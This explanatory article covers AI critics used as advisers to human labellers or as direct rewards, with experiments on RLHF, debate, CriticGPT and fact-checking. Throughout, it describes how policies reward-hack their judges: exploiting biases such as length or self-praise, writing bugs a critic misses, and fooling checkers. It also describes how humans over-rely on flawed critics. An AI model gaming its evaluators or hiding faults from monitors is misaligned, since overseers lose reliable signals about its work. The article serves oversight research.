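# AI critics as advisers to human judges and as direct reward signals in training

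## What is an AI critic, and where can it be placed in training?

An AI critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's output. The output might be a summary, a proof or a computer program, and the critic may respond with written comments, a score, or both. Developers can show the critic's comments to a person, who then judges the output. They can also use the critic's own verdict as the reward when training the other model. Developers use critics in both ways because language models produce more text and code than people can check, and some of it is too hard for people to check.

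### How judgements train a language model

After its first phase of training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. A judge gives the answer a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This loop often repeats for thousands or millions of batches.

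The core of the update is the direction in which the weights must move to make an answer more likely, multiplied by a single number for how good the answer was. That number is usually relative. For example, if two answers to one prompt score 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the number is +0.3 for the first answer and −0.3 for the second. A critic's explanation of a fault affects this kind of training only by changing that number.

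In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on human judgements. People cannot score every answer in a long training run, so developers first collect a limited set of judgements, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. The reward model can score any new answer, and its scores serve as the reward used to train the first model.

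Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judgements with a model's. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company Anthropic in which a model compared answers according to a short written set of principles, called a constitution. A newer form gives the model a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and the model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Much of the appeal is the price, which Lambert puts at less than a cent per AI judgement as of 2026, compared with a dollar or more for a human preference judgement. As a rule of thumb, he adds, human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but more biased.

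Systematic bias matters because the policy can exploit it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines reward hacking as getting more reward than the designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that sets the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term and random noise. In this model, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term instead of the quality. For instance, if a judge favours long answers, the policy can raise its score by padding them.

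### An older meaning of "critic"

The word "critic" already has a different meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic algorithms, the "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is a value network, a model that predicts how much reward is still to come. Suppose the value network predicts 0.45 at an early word and the finished answer earns 0.73. The answer turned out 0.28 better than expected from that point, so the algorithm strengthens the choices that followed. An AI critic instead reads an answer and finds fault with it. Its errors can change which answers earn a high reward, whereas a value network's errors can make learning slower or less stable but don't change the reward, which comes from elsewhere.

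### One program, four placements

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a critic finding a security flaw in code. ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". Its solution checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". The check looks sensible and works in ordinary cases, but it also accepts a path such as "/safedir_private/passwords.txt", which is outside the directory. CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4, commented that the check was insecure because users could get around it with similarly named directories or symbolic links (files that redirect to another location). It added that a different Python function would be safer.

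Developers can send that comment to four different places.

| Where the critic's findings go | Who decides | What reaches the policy | How often the critic runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a human labeller | The labeller | The score of a reward model trained on labellers' choices | Once per labelled answer, while developers collect judgements |
| Straight into the reward | The critic | The critic's score, or a rubric total | On every answer the policy writes in training |
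| To an AI judge | The AI judge | The judge's score | On every answer the policy writes in training |
| Into a rewrite | Nobody scores; a model applies the critique | No number, only a corrected text to imitate | Once per revision, while developers build the data set |

Suppose a labeller has to choose between the flawed program and a clumsier one that is safe. Without help, the labeller may well prefer the flawed one because its code is neater. With the critic's comment, the labeller only has to check whether a path in "/safedir_private" gets through. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue for such help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* on the grounds that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. The labeller can also overrule the critic. When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors reviews that the critic had already filled in, the contractors often deleted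 some of its comments, and sometimes edited them or added their own. The labeller's choice between the programs then becomes one training example for the reward model. When the policy later writes a new program with the same weakness, neither the critic nor the labeller looks at it, so whether it gets a low score depends on how well the reward model has generalised from such examples.

A critic's verdict can be used directly as the reward, without a human labeller. In the simplest version, the program gets a reward of 0 if the critic reports a flaw and 1 if it does not. A rubric gives a finer scale. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model marks each criterion 0 or 1 and a weighted combination of the marks becomes the reward. For example, a rubric might give the file program 5 points for rejecting every path outside "/safedir",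 3 for returning a file and 2 for a clear error message. A critic that spots the flaw awards 5 of the 10 points, but one that misses it awards all 10, and training then makes programs with that flaw more common.

Bai and colleagues used a less direct version. Before reinforcement learning, their AI evaluator compared pairs of answers for harmlessness, and they trained a reward model on its choices and on human judgements of helpfulness. The evaluator therefore judged a fixed set of pairs rather than every answer produced during reinforcement learning.

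An AI judge can also do the labeller's job. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of the policy writes a solution, another writes a critique of it, and a weaker model reads both and votes on whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample the judge eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes for the solution, and the critic receives the remainder, so six votes of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the file program example, a comment that convinced the judge in seven votes of eight would leave the program with a reward of 0.125. The critic is an adviser here because another model decides, but it also earns a reward for persuading that model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a similar design, treating debate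 as a way to produce reward labels and leaving the critic free to agree with the solution.

Finally, the comment can go to a model that repairs the program. It swaps the faulty check for the safer function, and developers train the policy to imitate the corrected version word by word. In the first stage of Bai and colleagues' method, the model criticised its own answer using a principle drawn at random from the constitution, then rewrote the answer. It repeated this several times, and the researchers trained on the final text. This placement keeps more of the critique's content than a score can, since the policy imitates the repair itself. However, a mistaken critique can put errors directly into the text that the policy copies.

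Lambert describes a more recent variant from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. A model checks the policy's coding attempts against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds a bug. Training then moves the policy's predictions without the hint closer to its predictions with the hint.

### Two routes to a reward

The adviser arrangement usually ends in an AI reward too, so it is misleading to describe the choice as one between human judgement and AI reward. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) expected human time to be too expensive for people to judge every case, and proposed training a model on human verdicts to decide most of them. Bai and colleagues likewise observe that in ordinary RLHF the signal comes from a preference model and not from immediate human oversight.

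On either route, the policy is therefore trained on a score from a model. When the critic is an adviser, a labeller considers its comments, and a reward model learns from the resulting labels. The labeller can reject an invented bug before it becomes training data. But the extra steps can also introduce errors, since the labeller may trust a false comment and the reward model may learn the wrong lesson from a correct label. When the critic provides the reward directly, there are fewer steps and it examines each new answer itself, but nobody checks its verdicts before they affect the policy.

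The two routes also differ in how they keep up with a changing policy. Leike and colleagues note that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models because no new feedback closes the loopholes. On the adviser route, the remedy is to have people judge the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on the results, which takes human time in every round. An AI critic that supplies the reward directly can evaluate the latest answers immediately, but this helps only if it detects the new exploits in them.

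### Where the idea came from

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested training a system both to answer questions and to point out flaws in answers, since some flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. But a reported flaw may itself be wrong, and so may the objection to it, so they proposed a full debate. Two AI agents take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a human picks the winner. In their example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The human only has to follow the line of argument that decides the dispute, rather than survey every consideration about holidays.

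The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it treats as an empirical question. It supports the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who can only check proposed solutions can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify but may be hard to find. With two perfect debaters, a judge of the same power could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. This result shows only what debate could achieve in principle, because real debaters are not perfect and human judges are not algorithms.

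Later in 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling. Developers first train an assistant on a narrow task that people can evaluate. The assistant then helps people evaluate a more capable model, which may help them evaluate the next. For example, a person training a model to write fantasy novels would otherwise have to read each novel in full. Assistants could summarise the plot, track the development of characters and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow into larger ones as each model helped evaluate the next.

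Both proposals kept a human as the judge. In 2022 the work split into two lines. At OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques for human evaluators. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues used AI verdicts as the training signal for harmlessness and reduced human input to roughly ten principles and a few examples.

### Why the placement matters

One reason is the volume of work. Contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique of one answer. At that pace, 500 programs would take more than 400 hours, and a training run may go through thousands of batches. Choosing between two answers is presumably quicker than writing a critique, but people still couldn't work fast enough to keep up.

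Spending more on human judges helps less when the outputs themselves are hard to evaluate. Leike and colleagues list outputs that people struggle to evaluate even one at a time, including machine code, a corporate network design, and a gene introduced into an ecosystem, whose effects appear only later. In a 2024 talk, Leike said that developers could still pay people to judge most current tasks, but that this would eventually stop working. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become more difficult as the gap between a system and its overseer widens, especially at machine scale and speed. They say Google DeepMind's approach therefore does not rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems.

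If AI has to take part in the judging, developers still have to choose whether it advises a human judge or makes the decision itself. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor, a system that watches a model for bad behaviour, as a training signal could teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. The same concern applies to critics. Using a critic to set the reward for file-handling programs might teach the policy to write bugs that the critic overlooks. The developers would then be unable to rely on that critic as an independent check on the finished model.

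## Why would a model in training learn to game its critic?

If a critic reliably scores one kind of answer too highly, training makes that kind of answer more common. A policy can therefore learn to write bugs that its critic overlooks without planning to deceive the critic.

### Why training raises the bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Bias is error that depends on some feature of the answer, so it recurs whenever that feature does, while noise is error that no feature predicts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge adds 0.1 to the score of any answer that contains self-praise. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and answers 2 and 3 happen to contain it. The table compares a prompt early in training, when the answers differ greatly in quality,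 with a later prompt on which they are all equally good.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 (self-praise) | Answer 3 (self-praise) | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: true quality | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Early: score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Early: score minus average | +0.35 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Later: true quality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later: score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Later: score minus average | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

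Early on, the update mainly favours good answers over bad ones. It also slightly favours self-praise, because the two answers with self-praise average +0.05. On the later prompt, the update favours self-praise by the same amount but favours nothing else, because only self-praise separates the answers. The same happens on a prompt so hard that all four answers are equally wrong.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, strengthens the effect. It also divides each relative score by the group's standard deviation, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward signals. In the table, this turns the average push towards self-praise into about +0.16 for the early prompt and +1 for the later one. A small bias can therefore produce a full-sized update wherever the policy's answers no longer differ in quality.

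Random errors in a judge's verdicts, unlike systematic ones, largely cancel out over many batches. Training reinforces the features of a bad answer that was accepted by chance, but the next such answer has different features. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, at random. If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0, a good answer earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, which slows learning, but training still favors good answers.

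Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on Python programming problems. They inverted every test result for a random 20% of groups of answers. The trained model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the score of a model trained on accurate results, although the confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. They drew the errors afresh each time a prompt came up, so there was no persistent blind spot for the model to find. Random errors can do more harm in other settings. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whose training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

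*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why true quality often rises first and falls later. The paper treats the achievable policies as a many-sided solid and each reward as a direction. Moving in the direction of the judge's reward also raises true quality at first, provided that direction is less than a right angle from the direction of true quality. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face. The new direction still raises the judge's score, but it may lower true quality.

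### Which mistakes does training find?

Training does not exploit every mistake a judge makes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers using a deliberately faulty checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound working, and accuracy reached 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Under an accurate checker, accuracy was 85.6%.

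The outcome of training depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. A common habit led to collapse if it went with wrong answers. If it went with right answers, training reached a plateau, since the model collected full reward whether or not it solved the problem. A rare habit that went with wrong answers usually disappeared before it did any damage. In the work on rubric-based training, policies likewise exploited a judge's bias sooner when the feature it favoured already tended to appear in good answers.

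A judge's error rate on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to its safety as a reward. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept answers close to the right number. Accepting near misses only above or only below that number produced fewer errors at the start than accepting both, but it gave worse results, apparently because it steadily pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

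Wrongful rejections were much less harmful. Even a checker that rejected every English answer merely delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector fail. Because a policy gets more reward by avoiding answers that a judge wrongly rejects and producing answers that the judge wrongly accepts, false acceptance is the main concern when a critic supplies the reward.

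### How Gao and colleagues measured the effect

The classic measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Asking people to rate every version of the policy would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against the proxies and used the gold model's score to measure its real progress.

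They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original policy's. If x is the square root of that divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

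- best-of-n: x(α − βx)
- reinforcement learning: x(α − β log x)

The number α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at x = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at x = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers would keep raising the proxy's score but lower the gold score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

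Larger proxies and more labels reduced the damage from over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving too far from the original helped no more than stopping earlier would have. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers that no longer resemble the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers in that data were always better, the proxy may continue to reward length long after it has stopped helping. A bias can thus be harmless on ordinary answers and become serious only once training has changed what the policy writes. They also considered a proxy whose score is true quality plus an unrelated error, where both follow a bell curve with the same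 spread. Picking a high-scoring answer then selects partly for a lucky error, and only half of the apparent gain is real. The real gain still keeps growing, however, so this kind of error cannot explain the fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against fixed AI judges and found no clear initial rise in accuracy on unseen problems, which stayed flat or fell as the judges accepted more answers.

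Gao and colleagues had found no simple law for the effect of the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Optimising beyond that limit risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

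Collecting new labels as the policy changes also reduces over-optimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of labelling, reward model training and policy training four times, again with a model in place of the human. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the gains shrank after the third round and some over-optimisation remained. The most reliable method kept all the earlier labels and restarted the policy from its original weights each time. When training continued from an over-optimised policy instead, the problem was hard to correct.

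The labels in all of these gold-model experiments are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. A critic that advises the labeller is meant to reduce such errors.

### When does gaming pay if a human decides?

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how a critic's errors can get through a human judge. Suppose the human follows the critic's verdict with probability d and otherwise judges alone. The policy can produce a bad pattern, such as code that looks careful but skips a necessary check. The critic accepts this pattern 90% of the time, and the unaided human accepts it 30% of the time. Its average reward is

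0.9d + 0.3(1 − d) = 0.3 + 0.6d

Honest work on hard prompts often fails, so suppose it earns a reward of 0.6 whoever judges it. Gaming the critic earns 0.3 + 0.6d, where d is how much the human defers to the critic, so gaming earns more than honest work when d is greater than 0.5. At d = 1, the human approves whatever the critic approves, so the reward is the same as if the critic gave it directly.

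The human can also be the weaker judge. The critic might accept a second pattern, perhaps a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer, 30% of the time and the human 90%. This pattern earns 0.9 − 0.6d, so gaming increases the model's reward when d is below 0.5, and does so most when the human ignores the critic entirely. A third pattern, which both accept 90% of the time, earns 0.9 whatever d is.

| Average reward | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 | d = 1 |
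|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on hard prompts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pattern that mainly fools the critic | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Pattern that mainly fools the human | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Pattern that fools both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the policy can produce both of the first two bad patterns, no level of deference makes honest work the better choice. At d = 0.5 all three earn the same, and at any other value one of the bad patterns earns more. Improving a judge is more effective than changing the level of deference. If the critic accepted the first pattern only 50% of the time, that pattern would never earn more than 0.5, even from a human who always deferred.

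The incentive to game the critic also depends on the difficulty of the task. On easy prompts where honest work earns 0.95, none of the patterns earns more than honest work. On prompts where honest work earns only 0.4, the first pattern earns more once d exceeds about 0.17. People probably also defer to the critic most on the hardest prompts, because they have little else to judge by, so the incentive is likely to be greatest there.

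In a loosely similar experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the policy did not exploit a faulty pattern that the checker rewarded only half the time, according to Gupta and Joshi. The arithmetic above doesn't fully explain this, because honest answers earned only about 0.2 at the start of training, less than the pattern would have earned.

Real labellers do not defer to the critic at random, either. They can reject a false bug report after testing it, which makes the adviser arrangement safer than the formula suggests. But when the critic misses a bug, the labeller has no comment to test and must find the bug alone. They may also search less carefully because the critic found nothing. Experiments on over-reliance can measure how often people follow a wrong critic.

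### What else decides the outcome

The pattern that fools both judges shows why it matters whether their errors overlap. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the effect for a panel of J judges whose scores are averaged. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

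σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.5, the panel is only as reliable as about 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between them. Developers also can't find shared errors by looking for disagreement. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would if long answers were better, and only an outside check can distinguish the two cases.

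AI judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. It is less clear whether choosing models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers and found about as much correlation across developers as within them. Choosing between answers is closer to what a critic does, so a critic from another developer may add little independence.

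A human judge may add more if they notice faults the critic misses. But the critic's advice can also lead the judge to miss the same faults, because a judge who would have spotted a fault without advice may accept the critic's incorrect assessment that the answer is sound.

Each answer the policy submits to a judge is another chance to hit an error. In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, the bound on how far the chosen answer's score can overstate its quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises it by about 70%. That growth is slow, but the analysis covers a search whose candidates stay within the range where the judges' errors are well understood. Training can move the policy outside that range, and what the policy learns from one answer that hits an error affects all its later answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge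 that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

When a critic advises human judges, a reward model trained on their labels scores most of the policy's answers. In each round of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the stand-in for the human labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained against the reward model for 6,000 steps. A run in the arithmetic study by Egashira and colleagues scored 256 answers per step for up to 500 steps, or up to 128,000 answers. At such volumes, a reward model judges far more answers than the people who labelled its training data. It can also make errors that neither the labeller nor the critic would make. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies exploited the proxy reward models even though every label was correct. Better advice therefore removes only some of the errors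 that a policy can exploit.

Updating the judge can close loopholes, depending on where the corrections come from. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes repeated adaptation to a fixed scorer from cases where developers also revise the scorer in response. Wolf and colleagues' retraining worked because the new labels came from the gold model, whose labels were correct by definition. If the new labels come from people who defer to the same critic, retraining will teach the reward model the critic's mistakes again. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an accurate one on some training steps. Using the accurate checker every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy learned to solve the problem correctly but kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded.

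Finally, the critic may share its weights with the policy. A false belief that leads the model to write a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer. If they still share weights during training, each update to the policy also changes the critic and may make it more lenient towards the policy's current mistakes. A frozen copy avoids this drift but keeps the original blind spots. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), one model wrote answers, judged them and trained on its own verdicts, and its approval could rise while correctness stayed flat. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) also rewarded a model according to its own evaluations. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. Supplying the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

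## Do critics make human judges more accurate?

People find more flaws with a critic's help than alone. It is less clear that their final verdicts become more accurate, because people often follow the critic when it is wrong. Early experiments at OpenAI mostly examined the flaws people found. Since 2025, researchers have also measured how often people's verdicts are right and looked separately at cases where the AI made a mistake.

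### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. They then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

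Labellers helped by an AI critic found about 50% more flaws. On summaries that the model itself had written, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Minor flaws accounted for the largest increase, but the number of serious flaws they found also increased.

A longer list of flaws may contain more false ones, especially as labellers edited only about 15% of the critiques they adopted. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hidden flaw. Labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers also judged the labellers' other criticisms, and considered 71% of those made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without. With help, the average number of valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the average number of invalid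 ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

The task was fairly easy, since people took only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Labellers were also told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the model may partly have made up for reading they skipped.

A critic can only help a person with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models detect flaws that their critiques leave out. They generated two summaries for each question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they asked the model whether each summary had a flaw and kept the one it judged less likely to have one. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, people rated how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder criticism. The first method chose better summaries, so the model's judgements contained information that its critiques did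 not. This gap did not shrink in larger models. Results on other tasks varied, and on simple addition the second method worked better.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes problems that models recognise but "can't or don't articulate". In some of these cases, the model may not have found a specific flaw. For example, it might predict one because it recognises the style of a careless writer. Either way, this is a disadvantage of using a critic as an adviser, because a person who reads its comments gets only what the model can explain, whereas a score used directly as a reward can reflect everything the model detects. However, nobody can check a low score that comes without an explanation.

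### Critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a policy trained to write critiques that human contractors would rate highly, but a contractor who cannot find a bug also cannot tell that a critique has missed it.

The researchers had contractors plant bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. Each contractor added a subtle error, described it as a reviewer would, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered program, knowing one problem that a good critique had to mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and trained the critic to score well on it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs performed much worse.

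On programs with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught more of the bugs than human reviewers did. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments, and some did not know the programming libraries involved. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases. An earlier labeller had already noticed every error in this second set, so the result does not show how well CriticGPT finds natural errors that people miss.

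The researchers looked for errors in ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second labellers checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison does not isolate the effect of advice, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. It does suggest that a critic can direct people to answers worth rechecking, including the answers without code that made up most of this data.

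CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones without retraining the critic. They generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest sum of its reward model score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers did not know which bonus size would produce the best labels, because testing that would have required a separate training run for each.

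In the study by McAleese and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but they reported fewer false ones. A shorter CriticGPT critique would also have contained fewer false reports, but it would have missed more real bugs. Contractors working alone made the fewest false reports and wrote the least complete reviews. The paper reports that the teams outperformed CriticGPT alone, while Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite the same work as a case where the team did not outperform the AI. The two accounts differ because they rely on different measures.

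The teams' advantage came from filtering, since contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. In training, this filtering mostly corrects rejections of good work, which do less harm than acceptances of flawed work. The contractors found few bugs that the critic had missed.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured the accuracy of the final verdict. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and asked whether each was factually accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels, three for each sentence. The participants were less expert and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. In a talk about the project, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers described the design as a sandwich, with the AI better at fact-checking than the participants but worse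 than the experts.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict from the correctly formatted runs. Its confidence was the share of those runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 correctly formatted runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

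| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person without help | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people without help | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence judging the uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority of unassisted people, which is also below the AI.

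The last two rows use confidence-based routing, in which the human majority decided when the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower and the AI's verdict stood otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted human majority. An improvement of 10.8 points on 15% of the sentences adds about 1.6 points overall, which accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%.

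Routing cannot correct errors that the AI makes confidently. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 125 were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off, so no person saw those sentences. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, total accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. A policy trained against this system could still be rewarded for any false statement that the AI confidently accepts.

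### What should the judge see?

The next experiment tested which parts of the AI's work people should see when they judge the uncertain sentences. It compared ten conditions, one without help and nine with different displays, each with its own group of about 72 participants. This was a hard test for the assistant, because people were already more accurate than the AI on these sentences. The table gives individual accuracy in eight of the conditions.

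| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict only | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
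| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The other two displays contained no verdict, and neither caused significant over-reliance.

People relied too heavily on the AI when its verdict came with apparent support, either reasoning or a confidence figure. The confidence figure was low on all of these sentences and matched the AI's real accuracy fairly well, but people who saw it still relied on the AI too much. Warnings that the AI could be wrong did not prevent this either. People who saw the reasoning and verdict still followed the AI's mistakes when offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

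The average accuracy hides most of this effect. People who saw quotations, reasoning and a verdict were right 69.8% of the time overall, slightly more than the 67.3% of people without help. Since they were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, their accuracy when it was wrong must have been only about 45%, down from 61.5% without help. They behaved as if they copied the AI (the deference rate d in the earlier illustration) about half the time when it was right and a little over a quarter of the time when it was wrong. So they could somewhat tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to avoid being misled.

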